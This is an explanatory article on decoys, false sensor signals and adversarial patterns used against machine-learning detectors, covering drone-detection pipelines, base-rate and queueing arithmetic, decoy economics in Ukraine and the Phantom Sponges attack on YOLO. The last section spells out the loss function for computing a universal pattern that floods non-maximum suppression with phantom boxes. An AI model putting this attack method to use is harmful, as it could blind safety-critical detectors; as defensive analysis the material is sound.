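# Decoys and false sensor signals against machine-learning detection systems

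## What a decoy attack on an automated detector is

A decoy attack on an automated detector is a deliberate attempt to make it report targets where there are none. The detector may be software that looks for drones around an airport, vehicles in satellite images, pedestrians in front of a car or intruders on a computer network. The attacker may set up a dummy vehicle, transmit a false radar echo, or print a pattern that causes image software to draw boxes around empty road. In each case the detector reports something that is not a real target, and the rest of the system has to respond, which may use up computing time, a missile or a minute of somebody's attention.

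*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, observes that research on attacking machine learning has concentrated on inputs that make a model give a wrong answer, with much less work on inputs that make a system too slow or too costly to use. Decoys can do either, so the evidence on them is spread across several fields that rarely cite one another.

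Decoys are far older than machine-learning detectors. British bombers dropped chaff, strips of metal foil that reflect radar, over Hamburg in July 1943, and German radar operators could no longer pick out the aircraft among the echoes. German submarines released canisters that made a cloud of bubbles, which returned a sonar echo similar to a hull's. Armies on both sides set out dummy tanks of wood, canvas or inflated rubber for the enemy's reconnaissance aircraft to photograph. These decoys were all meant to deceive people, who watched a screen, listened to an echo or studied a photograph. From the autumn of 1943, Allied ships also towed noise-makers to draw off German torpedoes that steered automatically by sound, and navies and air forces have since used chaff and flares against missiles with radar or infrared seekers. Unlike a homing torpedo, which follows a rule that an engineer wrote,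 a learned detector follows a rule that a training procedure extracted from labelled examples, and it can go wrong in ways its builders did not foresee.

### One detection, from sensor to response

An imaginary surveillance post at the edge of an airfield watches for small drones. Its detection pipeline is the whole chain from the sensors, through the software, to a decision by a person or a machine. When a speck appears two kilometres out at dusk, the pipeline has to produce a decision about it.

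The post needs several kinds of sensor because each has weaknesses, which *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on detecting drones by sound, describes. Radar has a long range and measures distance directly, but a consumer drone reflects little and the ground reflects a lot. Cameras need light and a clear line of sight. Radio receivers can pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, but are of little use against a drone that flies itself and hardly transmits. Microphones pick up the propellers whenever the drone is in the air, but they have a shorter range and wind disturbs them. False alarms are therefore a problem even without an attacker. *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025), a survey, reports that early single-sensor systems had a high false alarm rate, and describes a move towards sensor fusion, which combines measurements from several sensors. Observation time is also limited,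 because a camera on a swivelling mount points at one thing at a time and a radar that dwells on a doubtful echo has less time for the rest of the sky.

The detector picks out candidates in each camera frame or radar sweep and scores each by how closely it resembles the drones in the training data. It reports those that score above a threshold and drops the rest. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines two errors for security software: a false positive is a normal event that the classifier labels as hostile, and a false negative is a hostile event that it labels as normal. At the airfield, the detector produces a false positive when it reports a gull as a drone and a false negative when it dismisses a drone as a gull. Lowering the threshold makes it report more drones but also more gulls, and raising it makes it report fewer of both. Precision is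 the share of detections that are real targets. If a post raises ten alarms and four are for drones, its precision is 40 per cent. High precision is harder to maintain when real drones are rarer.

These definitions don't quite fit decoys. If the attacker flies a cheap, empty drone to distract the post, the detector has made no mistake about what the object is. It is still useful to count a decoy reported as a target as a false positive, because the owner set up the post to find threats and the empty drone is not one.

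Image detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for one object, then remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). Common versions of NMS compare boxes with each other, and according to Gu and colleagues, the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes in the worst case. A thousand boxes make about half a million pairs, and ten thousand make about fifty million. The detector has little time to process them before the next frame arrives. In practice, the software often discards low-scoring boxes before NMS, so the actual delay depends on how engineers set it up.

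A tracker links detections in successive frames into tracks of single objects. A speck at dusk, for example, becomes worth attention once it has moved steadily for twenty frames. The tracker's work also grows with the number of objects. Because it retains information from earlier frames, a phantom object (one the software reports where no such object exists) can persist as a track for some time after the frame that produced it.

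After the tracker, a filter applies rules to remove tracks with an innocent explanation, such as an aircraft that broadcasts its identity or something that drifts with the wind. Filters take little computing power, but fewer of their rules work as decoys become more like drones. Once decoys fly at a drone's speed and height, no rule about speed and height can remove them without removing drones as well.

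The remaining detections go to a reviewer, who judges each one from a clip. If that takes thirty seconds, the post can review 120 detections an hour, and any beyond that wait in a queue or get a hastier look. The last stage is the response, which may be a jammer, an interceptor or a runway closure. Each interceptor used reduces the supply, and each runway closure costs the airport money whether or not the drone was real.

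A shortage at one stage does not necessarily make the whole post fail. Gu and colleagues argue that a slower model causes the system to fail only if the slowed stage lies on the path to the decision, the delay exceeds the slack in the schedule, and existing caps don't cut it short. It also matters whether delays accumulate from frame to frame and what the system does by default when an answer comes late. In their survey, they prefer bounded admission, which caps the work that may enter a computationally heavy stage, to a cap on the results that leave it, because by then the computer has already done the work. They acknowledge in general terms that bounded admission has a drawback. At the airfield, if the software keeps only the hundred highest-scoring candidates and a hundred phantoms outscore the one real drone, the cap limits the computer's workload but causes the software to discard the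 drone.

### Decoys, synthetic signatures and computed patterns

An attacker can introduce a false detection into this pipeline through the physical scene, the sensor or the model. A decoy, such as the dummy tank or the empty drone, is a physical object built to give a sensor the signature of something else. A synthetic signature is a false signal sent to a sensor or receiver when no matching object is present, such as a transmission that imitates a radar echo from an empty patch of sky. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that the attacker computes to make a model err. One example is a pattern of coloured patches that a particular detector classifies as a drone, though no person would.

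These attacks differ in whether they would still work if the airfield replaced its detector with a flawless one, which always reported exactly what the sensor data supported. A good decoy would still work, because the data really do show an object with a drone's signature. So would the false echo, because it is in the data and only its origin is false. The computed pattern would fail, because it doesn't resemble a drone and relies entirely on the flawed model's error.

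Each type of deception calls for a different remedy. Against a decoy, the defender needs more information about the object, preferably from a sensor that relies on different physics. For example, a kite with a metal reflector returns a radar echo but makes no propeller noise. Telling decoys from real targets after the system has detected both is called discrimination. If the decoy is an empty drone with real propellers, discrimination may require knowing what the drone carries. Against a synthetic signature, the defender can check where the signal came from or look for the object with another sensor. Against a computed pattern, the defender can try to repair or replace the model, but this would not help against a good dummy tank.

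These categories are harder to separate in practice than in the thought experiment. A printed pattern is a physical object too, so the distinction depends on why the detector errs. A crude dummy that fools software but would not fool a careful person belongs partly with the computed patterns, because it succeeds through a weakness in the model. A new model does not guarantee protection against computed patterns. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by a US non-profit research organisation, describes how an attacker can compute a pattern against a stand-in model and expect it to work on the real one if the two are similar enough.

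Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the design of the model. It describes this as a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks, which it describes as the most practical, assume little or no such knowledge. Someone can build a dummy tank without knowing anything about the model, as long as they know what a tank looks like to the sensor.

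### What the attacker wants

Sometimes the attacker wants the defender to act on the decoy, such as by firing an interceptor at an empty drone or a missile at a dummy launcher. One success may be enough, so making a decoy realistic matters more than making many of them. The attacker gains from the exchange if the decoy cost less than the weapon used against it.

Flooding exhausts the defender's capacity by causing more false detections than a later stage of the pipeline can handle. The individual decoys can be poor, as long as each one uses up a comparison, a track or a look. At the airfield, a real drone that arrives during a flood may get a high score and a correct label, then sit in the queue until it has finished its mission. In that case, the pipeline as a whole misses the drone because of the false positives, even though the detector made no error about it.

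An attacker can also try to make operators lose trust in the detector. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), an early paper on attacking learned systems, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues asked whether an adversary could degrade an intrusion detector, software that watches a network for break-ins, until its administrators had to disable it. Their 2010 paper adds that users who notice a system failing may abandon it, and that a failure nobody notices may be worse. MITRE's catalogue entry *Erode AI Model Integrity*, which covers attacks that wear down confidence over time, mentions that the victim spends time and money fixing the system and meanwhile does the system's job by hand. This aim is the slowest to achieve and perhaps the easiest to sustain, since the attacker can stop sending decoys once the operators have muted the alarm or raised its threshold too high for it to go off.

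Each of these aims calls for different evidence, and a false detection on a researcher's screen does not show that a decoy achieves any of them. To assess diversion, one would want to know how many interceptors went to decoys; to assess exhaustion, how long real targets waited and how many the post missed; and to assess distrust, what operators did over weeks of false alarms.

### Where security taxonomies place it

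Computer security has long distinguished attacks on integrity from attacks on availability, and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues applies this distinction to machine learning. An integrity violation forces a system to work against its purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' or processes' "timely and reliable access to its services". The taxonomy's remaining category, privacy compromise, does not apply to decoys. A single false drone detection at the airfield is an integrity violation, because the system has given the wrong answer the attacker wanted. A thousand such violations in an hour add up to an availability attack.

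The NIST taxonomy has no obvious category for this. Its index lists four kinds of availability violation for predictive systems, which classify or forecast. Three are forms of poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. The fourth is the energy-latency attack, which makes a model consume more power or time. Phantom boxes that overload NMS fit this last category reasonably well, but dummy vehicles that take up an analyst's time do not, because the model still runs at its normal speed.

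The older scheme of Barreno and colleagues comes closer because it ties the categories to the kind of error. In their 2006 version, an integrity attack produces false negatives, and an availability attack produces so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. The 2010 version narrows availability attacks to those that cause denial of service, usually through false positives. A second axis separates causative attacks, which influence the training, from exploratory ones, which leave the trained model alone and send it awkward inputs. Under this scheme, decoys are exploratory availability attacks. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a study of a related detector, calls such an attack a "red herring" attack when it uses junk data to cause false alarms, but leaves it outside the paper's scope. The fit is still imperfect, because Barreno and colleagues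 had in mind a filter that blocks legitimate traffic by mistake and so harms the innocent sender, whereas at a surveillance post most of the harm falls on whoever has to sort the alarms.

ATLAS includes this burden on analysts as technique AML.T0046, "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data", which covers data that increase the number of detections and so make analysts waste time reviewing and correcting wrong inferences. The entry dates from May 2021 and cites no references. MITRE rates its maturity as "Feasible", the lowest of the three grades defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), which means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" would require success in an exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" would require an attacker to have used it in a real incident. The low grade probably reflects what has reached a catalogue centred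 on computer security. Attackers have sent large numbers of decoy drones against Ukraine's air defences, although that alone does not show how well a learned detector performs against decoys. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, the page for the same technique in its companion catalogue of countermeasures, repeats the definition but has none of the artifacts through which that catalogue connects attacks with defences.

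The entry now also covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and refer some of their actions to a person for approval. An attacker may overwhelm that person with low-severity events or approval requests. As at the airfield, the bottleneck is the reviewer's limited time. But the events in an agent's log may be genuine and merely trivial, so a more accurate detector would not reduce their number, and the defender has to decide instead which ones a person should review.

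## Theory: base rates, review capacity and the cost of false alarms

Review capacity matters less when precision is high, and precision depends on both how common real targets are and how well the detector recognises them.

### Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Let b be the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the detector examines. Let d be the true-positive rate, the chance that a real target sets off an alarm, and f the false-positive rate, the chance that anything else does. Of all the objects the detector examines, a share b × d are real targets that set off an alarm, and a share (1 − b) × f are other objects that set one off. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

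precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

By Bayes' rule, if one object in a thousand is a target and the detector is a hundred times as likely to flag a target as any other object, it will still raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this rule to intrusion detectors and argued that the false alarm rate is what limits their usefulness. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), works through an imagined office network whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is 66 per cent. Cutting the detection rate to 70 per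 cent lowers precision only to 58 per cent. But a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2 per cent, even with perfect detection.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best few came close to meeting it. He had chosen the base rate by judgement and wanted later work to measure it. His argument holds for other base rates as long as intrusions are rare.

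According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting can help a great deal with ordinary false alarms, because the detector can scan the object again. If a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate errs independently on each scan, only one harmless object in 10,000 will set off two alarms in a row. Waiting helps much less with decoys, since a decoy that resembles a target on one scan will usually resemble it on the next.

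### A worked example

In this invented example, a surveillance network follows 10,000 tracks a night, of which 50 are real threats. The detector flags 95 per cent of the threats and 1 per cent of everything else, producing 47.5 true alarms and 99.5 false ones on an average night. Precision is therefore 32 per cent. The reviewers can check 150 alarms a night, so they check all 147.

An attacker then adds 200 decoys, and the detector flags 80 per cent of them as threats. The 160 extra alarms bring the total to 307, and precision falls to 15 per cent. The reviewers still check 150 alarms, and if they choose at random, they see about 23 real threats. The detector finds as many threats as before, but the reviewers do not see about 24 of them.

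The damage is this large because the reviewers had so little spare capacity that four decoys would have filled it. If the reviewers had been able to check 300 alarms, the same 200 decoys would have hidden only about one real threat.

Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first works better than reviewing alerts at random if decoys score lower than real threats, but if all the decoys score higher, the reviewers see no real threats.

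The network could raise the detector's threshold. Suppose the detector then flags only 80 per cent of threats, 0.2 per cent of harmless tracks and 60 per cent of decoys. Alternatively, the network could keep the old threshold and add a filter that removes 70 per cent of the decoy alarms but also 5 per cent of the true alarms.

| Situation | Alarms | Real threats among them | Precision | Real threats reviewed |
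|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 147 | 47.5 | 32% | 47.5 |
| 200 decoys | 307 | 47.5 | 15% | 23 |
| 200 decoys, higher threshold | 180 | 40 | 22% | 33 |
| 200 decoys, filter | 193 | 45 | 23% | 35 |
| 200 decoys, both remedies | 94 | 38 | 40% | 38 |

Each remedy increases the number of threats reviewed during the attack, but it also discards some threats before review. With the higher threshold, the detector misses ten threats a night instead of 2.5, even on nights without decoys, when the reviewers would have had time to check every alarm. The filter discards only about 2.4 threats a night, but it needs a way to tell decoys from threats, and its performance depends on the attacker not improving the decoys.

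The filter also performs better than the higher threshold if the attacker sends more of the same decoys. With 400 decoys, the reviewers see about 15 threats without any remedy, 20 with the higher threshold and 28 with the filter. With both remedies they still see all 38 that remain, assuming that the filter removes the same shares after the threshold changes. The alternative is to hire more reviewers, but checking all 307 alarms would take roughly twice as many, and they would have little to do on most nights.

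### How delay grows

The example counts alarms over a whole night and ignores when they arrive. The reviewer at the airfield post can handle 120 alarms an hour. In the simplest queueing model, alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate, and one reviewer takes them in order. The time for each review also varies at random, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The mean time from an alarm to the end of its review is then:

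mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The mean delay is one minute at 60 alarms an hour, three minutes at 100 and twelve minutes at 115. An attacker therefore needs only a few decoys to cause a long delay when the reviewer is already close to capacity. Once alarms arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows without limit. At 150 alarms an hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, so after four hours a new alarm waits an hour.

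A drone that appears two kilometres away and flies at 20 metres a second arrives in 100 seconds. In this model, the reviewer finishes too late for 19 per cent of alarms when 60 come in each hour, for 57 per cent at 100 and for 87 per cent at 115. These are long-run averages, and a queue close to capacity can take hours to reach them. For a short attack, it is simpler to calculate the total review time, which is 50 minutes for 100 decoy alarms raised at once.

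A real reviewer may not take alarms in order. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, model a control room in which an attacker sets off alarms with feints, harmless actions meant to draw attention from real attacks. In the version they solve exactly, a reviewer leaves the current alarm when a new one arrives. The chance that an inspection stays unfinished rises with the product of the arrival rate and the inspection time, so doubling the time it takes to judge a feint has the same effect as doubling the rate of alarms. If alarms arrive every 15 seconds on average and each takes 15 seconds to inspect, then under their formula even a fully capable reviewer has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing an inspection.

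Huang and Zhu's defence makes the next few alarms less noticeable while the reviewer works. In the same case, hiding the next three would raise the chance of finishing the inspection from 37 to 98 per cent, but any real attack among those three would have to wait. Their earlier paper, *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021), likewise found that risk was lowest when reviewers deliberately ignored a certain number of alarms. In the later paper's simulations, the best policy reduced risk by up to 20 per cent. That policy gave no benefit when feints required a tenth of the resources of real attacks and made up more than 80 per cent of the total. Both papers rely on simulated reviewers, so their percentages are less certain than the general finding that heavier workloads leave more inspections unfinished.

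Huang and Zhu also gave the simulated attacker a fixed budget. When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, a larger share of feints always increased the risk. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the attacker did best with roughly equal numbers of each, because every feint took substantial money away from real attacks.

### The limit on telling decoys from targets

The more differently decoys and targets appear to the sensor, the better a filter can tell them apart. The total variation distance measures this difference. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible measurements, between the probability that a target's measurement falls in the set and the probability that a decoy's does. It is 0 if targets and decoys produce identical distributions of measurements, and 1 if they never produce the same measurement.

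A detector raises an alarm for some particular set of measurements. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate on decoys is the difference for that set, so it can't exceed the largest difference:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022), a paper about what synthetic data reveal, credits this standard result to the literature on hypothesis testing. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to software that monitors AI agents, and notes that if two conditions produce identical measurements, no detector restricted to those measurements can distinguish them. More training data and computing power can bring a detector closer to the limit but can't raise it.

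Suppose the sensor reduces each object to one number. The numbers for targets and decoys each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The total variation distance, which is the largest possible gap between the share of targets flagged and the share of decoys flagged, is then 0.38. A detector reaches this limit with a threshold halfway between the averages, where it flags 69 per cent of targets and 31 per cent of decoys. If the operator wants to flag 95 per cent of targets, the detector must also flag 74 per cent of decoys.

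A second, independent sensor of equal quality raises the limit to 0.52. At 95 per cent detection, the pair would flag 59 per cent of decoys. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), which studies how to detect tampered models, includes a lemma that bounds the gain from an added measurement. An independent measurement never reduces the total variation distance, and increases it by at most the measurement's own distance. If the decoy also imitates the second sensor's signal perfectly, that sensor's distance is zero and it adds nothing.

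The filter in the worked example kept 95 per cent of true alarms and 30 per cent of decoy alarms, a difference of 0.65. Matching those rates would take five such sensors, all independent, or a single sensor on which targets and decoys were about 2.2 standard deviations apart. The invented rates were therefore rather optimistic for a good decoy, though perhaps not for a crude one.

The calculation also assumes that all decoys come from one known distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) examines a similar problem in software for detecting AI-written essays. If one student in ten writes within a distance of 0.05 from AI text, a detector that catches 80 per cent of AI text must wrongly flag at least 7.5 per cent of students on average. The same reasoning applies to a mixture of good and crude decoys. If half of the decoys are within 0.05 of real targets, a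 detector that flags 80 per cent of targets must flag at least 37.5 per cent of all decoys, however crude the other half are.

The defender usually has to estimate the distance from examples. Garland points out that two groups must differ if a classifier can tell them apart, but they may still differ if it can't, because a better classifier might succeed. So if the airfield's software confuses decoys with drones, its owner can't tell from this alone whether to buy a new sensor or train a new model.

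### When a decoy pays for itself

Reviewers are one resource that decoys can use up, and interceptors are another. In money, a decoy pays for itself when:

chance that the defender engages it × cost of the interceptor > cost of the decoy

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, uses a similar test, which is whether engaging a decoy costs the adversary more than the decoy costs the deceiver. He puts the price of Russian decoy drones at under $10,000, Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone at $2,500, and Western surface-to-air missiles at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but news outlets give similar prices for interceptors. The table combines his figures with those in Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) and Libertad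 Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla interceptores de 20.000 euros para contrarrestar los drones a reacción* (2026). The assumptions are that the decoy costs $10,000 and that the defender fires once.

| Interceptor | Reported price | Chance of engagement needed to break even | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | Cannot break even | Maurin |
| Interceptor drones generally | $3,000–5,000 | Cannot break even | Military Times |
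| Planned interceptors for jet-powered drones | $20,000–25,000 | 40–50% | Libertad Digital |
| APKWS guided rocket | About $35,000 | 29% | Libertad Digital |
| AIM-9X missile | About $500,000 | 2% | Libertad Digital |
| NASAMS missile | Slightly over $1 million | 1% | Military Times |
| Patriot missile | Over $3 million | 0.3% | Military Times |

A decoy costs the defender more than the attacker even if the defender fires a Patriot at only one in 300, but it costs the attacker more if the defender uses interceptor drones, even if the defender fires at every decoy. The result for interceptor drones is less certain because they often miss. Military Times reports an average success rate of over 60 per cent, which implies at most 1.7 interceptors for each drone destroyed, or about $5,000 to $8,300. But the same article reports about 6,300 interceptor flights in one month and just over 1,500 drones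 destroyed, or about four flights per success. If every flight used up an interceptor, each success would cost about $12,600 to $21,000, and the decoy would cost the defender more than the attacker. Some interceptors probably return unused, which would make the actual cost lower.

The cheapest interceptors may be too slow for some drones. Russia's jet-powered drones can reach 600 kilometres an hour, according to Libertad Digital, which is why Ukraine is developing interceptors that cost $20,000. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of intercepting one of these drones at between $2,000 and $4 million. A decoy that flew as fast would force the defender towards more expensive interceptors, though it would presumably cost more to build than a slower one.

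Comparing monetary costs also leaves out scarcity. Tom's Hardware's *US and Gulf states race for Ukrainian interceptor drones* (2026) reports that Patriot missiles are in short supply and that sustained Patriot operation takes about 90 people, whereas one person can launch and control an interceptor drone. A missile fired at a decoy is not available for the next real attack, whatever its price. The same spending is also a greater burden for Ukraine than for Russia, whose economy Military Times describes as nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's.

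The condition also leaves out the damage a real weapon would do. A defender whose interceptor always hits should fire when the chance that the object is real, multiplied by the damage it would cause, exceeds the cost of firing. Suppose the damage would be $10 million and the interceptor costs $3 million. At the 32 per cent precision of the worked example, the expected loss from ignoring an alarm is $3.2 million, so the defender should fire. If decoys lower precision to 15 per cent, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million, and the decoys help the attacker without drawing any interceptors, because the defender does better to hold fire and let some real weapons through.

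### Choosing what to shoot at

The attacker can anticipate this calculation. In a simple game, the attacker sends either a decoy or a real weapon, and the defender, who can't tell them apart, either fires or holds. The attacker should send only decoys, which are cheaper, if the defender always fires, and only real weapons if the defender never does. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, each side mixes its choices. The share of real weapons then equals the interceptor's cost divided by the damage, which is 30 per cent with the figures above. If a real drone costs $35,000 and a decoy $10,000, the defender fires at all but one object in 400.

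With a $2,500 interceptor, holding fire would make sense only if the share of real weapons fell below one in 4,000. At that price, this attacker would lose money by sending decoys. The game assumes that interceptors are unlimited and never miss, and that the defender cannot tell decoys from real weapons.

Operations researchers have studied cases in which the attacker has limited weapons and some ability to tell decoys from targets. Hershaft's *Effectiveness of Imperfect Decoys* (1968) calculates the chance that real targets survive when an attacker classifies objects imperfectly and assigns weapons on that basis. In a much simpler example with invented numbers, an attacker fires ten missiles at ten launchers, and each missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. On average, two launchers survive. If the defender adds ten perfect decoys, each object has only a 50 per cent chance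 of being fired at, so six launchers survive. If the attacker can instead flag 90 per cent of launchers and only 30 per cent of decoys, the ten missiles are spread over about twelve objects and four launchers survive, so the decoys save two launchers rather than four.

A shooter can also save ammunition by checking the result of each shot before firing again. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004), in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, review models of this tactic. If one missile has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing two at once gives a 99 per cent chance. Firing one, looking, and firing another only if the target survived gives the same 99 per cent but uses 1.1 missiles on average. The shooter needs an accurate look and time for a second shot. When incoming missiles leave time for only a few salvos, the best policy in their model is to hold some interceptors back at first and fire all that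 remain in the last salvo.

These models are about avoiding shots at targets that are already dead, but they can also describe decoys, since a shot at either is wasted. In one example, Glazebrook and Washburn value a target at 64 units. A look that shows for certain whether it is alive costs 8. A shot with a 50 per cent chance of killing it also costs 8, and one with a 20 per cent chance costs 3. If the target is less than 23 per cent likely to be alive, it is best to leave it. Between 23 and 26 per cent, the best choice is one 3-unit shot. From 26 per cent it is worth looking first, and once the probability is high enough it is better to shoot first. If a look could expose a decoy with the same certainty, it would be worth its cost for an alarm at 32 per cent precision. If decoys lowered precision to 15 per cent, it would not.

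Reports on whether a target has survived a shot are often unreliable. Glazebrook and Washburn prove that when targets and shots are identical and the number of shots is fixed, the shooter maximises the expected number of kills by always shooting at the target most likely to be alive, updating that probability after each report. This rule can fail when targets differ in value. In another of their examples, one target is certainly alive and worth 1, while a second is worth 4 but has only a 20 per cent chance of being alive. Each shot has a 50 per cent chance of killing a live target, so the immediate expected gain is larger for the certain target (0.5 against 0.4). But when the shooting may end at random after any shot, it can be better to try the doubtful target first, partly because the shooter learns from the result whether it is worth shooting at again.

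Atkinson and Kress, in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, model a defence that fires several salvos at each threat and assesses the damage after each salvo. They assume the threats are identical and arrive one at a time, so their defender does not have to choose between a decoy and a real weapon.

Glazebrook and Washburn's proof does not cover convincing decoys, because it assumes that what the shooter sees depends only on whether the target is alive or dead. A decoy has no more value than a wreck, but a good one looks like a live target until something hits it. A defender who applied the rule without allowing for this would fire as many shots at the decoy as at a real target.

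## Experiments on image detectors: false objects that overload the software

A computer processing video at 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds for each frame. If it takes longer, it has to skip frames or fall behind. Researchers have computed image patterns that make a detector propose thousands of nonexistent objects, and have measured how much this slows the software. Most of these experiments attack YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors that find all the objects in an image in a single pass.

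### From thousands of boxes to a few detections

YOLO produces a fixed number of candidate boxes for every image of a given size, however many objects the image contains. *Overload* (2023), a paper on slowing down detectors in small devices, reports a maximum of 25,200. Each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object), and a score for each class, such as car or person. The software multiplies the objectness score by the highest class score to get the candidate's confidence, and discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.25, about 80 candidates per image remained in the ordinary driving scenes tested in *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022).

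NMS removes the duplicates among those 80 boxes. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. NMS sorts the boxes from highest to lowest confidence, keeps the first, and removes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, typically 0.45. It then repeats this with the next remaining box until it has kept or removed them all.

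If all the boxes surround one object, NMS finishes after a single round. The worst case is a set of boxes that barely overlap. Then no round removes any box except the one it keeps, and n boxes require:

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2 comparisons

This comes to about 5,000 comparisons for 101 boxes and 184 million for 19,200.

Shapira and colleagues describe the same worst case, in which each round leaves one box fewer, but they call the running time factorial. That appears to be a mistake, because the total is the sum of the comparisons in each round, not their product. Ten boxes need 45 comparisons, whereas ten factorial is over 3.6 million. In their survey, Gu and colleagues call the running time "roughly quadratic", which fits the sum. The times Shapira and colleagues measured grow more slowly than that. NMS took 13 milliseconds with 9,000 boxes and 37 with 19,200, so the time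 rose 2.9 times while the worst-case number of comparisons rose 4.6 times. This is probably partly because graphics processors (GPUs) make many comparisons at once.

### Patterns that create phantom boxes

Daedalus, an early attack on non-maximum suppression (NMS), dates from 2019. It shrinks the detector's boxes until they overlap too little for NMS to remove them, which fills the final output with false detections. Its developers wanted to make the output wrong rather than slow the software down, and they computed a new pattern for each image.

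Shapira and colleagues first tried to slow the detector down with "sponge examples", an existing type of input that activates as many of a network's artificial neurons as possible so that the hardware can't skip any work. This failed on YOLO because ordinary images already activate most of its neurons. They then targeted NMS by computing a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to every frame of a video without further computation.

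The pattern minimises a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the training images:

loss = λ₁ × confidence shortfall + λ₂ × box area + λ₃ × lost overlap

- Confidence shortfall = (1/N) × the sum of (T − p) over all candidates that fail the confidence filter. N is the number of candidates, T is the threshold and p is the candidate's confidence for a class the attacker chooses, such as car. Reducing this term lifts more candidates over the threshold.
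- Box area = the average width × height of the candidates that pass the filter. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS removes fewer of them in each round.
- Lost overlap = the average of (1 − best IoU) over the objects detected in the original image, where the best IoU is the closest match among the detections in the attacked image. Reducing this term keeps the real objects in the output, so that the attack is harder to notice.

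The first and third terms conflict, because a frame full of phantom objects has less room for real ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₃ therefore add up to 1, and the attacker chooses how to divide the total between them.

The experiments covered three versions of the detector (YOLOv3, v4 and v5) and three image collections. From each collection, Shapira and colleagues took 1,500 images to compute the pattern and a further 500 to test it. For YOLOv5, a balanced pattern and the strongest one gave these averages:

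| Images | No attack | Balanced pattern | Strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD (driving) | 80 boxes, 2.2 ms | 9,000 boxes, 13 ms, 77% of objects kept | 19,200 boxes, 37 ms, 18% kept |
| MTSD (traffic signs) | 40 boxes, 2.1 ms | 8,700 boxes, 12 ms, 78% kept | 19,400 boxes, 37 ms, 10% kept |
| PASCAL VOC (general) | 50 boxes, 2.2 ms | 3,000 boxes, 5 ms, 72% kept | 18,200 boxes, 33 ms, 3.7% kept |

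The box counts are for candidates that reach NMS, and the times are for NMS alone. The balanced pattern works less well on general photographs because their objects can be anywhere in the frame. In driving scenes, objects tend to appear near the middle, which leaves the sides free for phantoms. Random coloured noise of the same strength did not slow NMS.

On the BDD driving images, the balanced pattern increased the total time per image by 45 per cent, while the detector still found 77 per cent of the original objects. In a separate test on 15 video clips, the frame rate fell from about 40 frames a second to about 16. The paper's summary presents these results together, but the video test used the strongest pattern, which kept only 18 per cent of the objects on BDD. An operator watching that video would see most of the real cars disappear from the detector's output. The paper also describes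 the rise in running time, from 12.3 to 31 seconds per clip, as a 251 per cent increase, but the increase is about 150 per cent.

### From a slower stage to a missed deadline

The video test also shows how a large slowdown in one stage becomes a smaller one overall. Gu and colleagues give a formula for stages that run one after another. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time, and an attack makes that stage A times slower, then:

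overall slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

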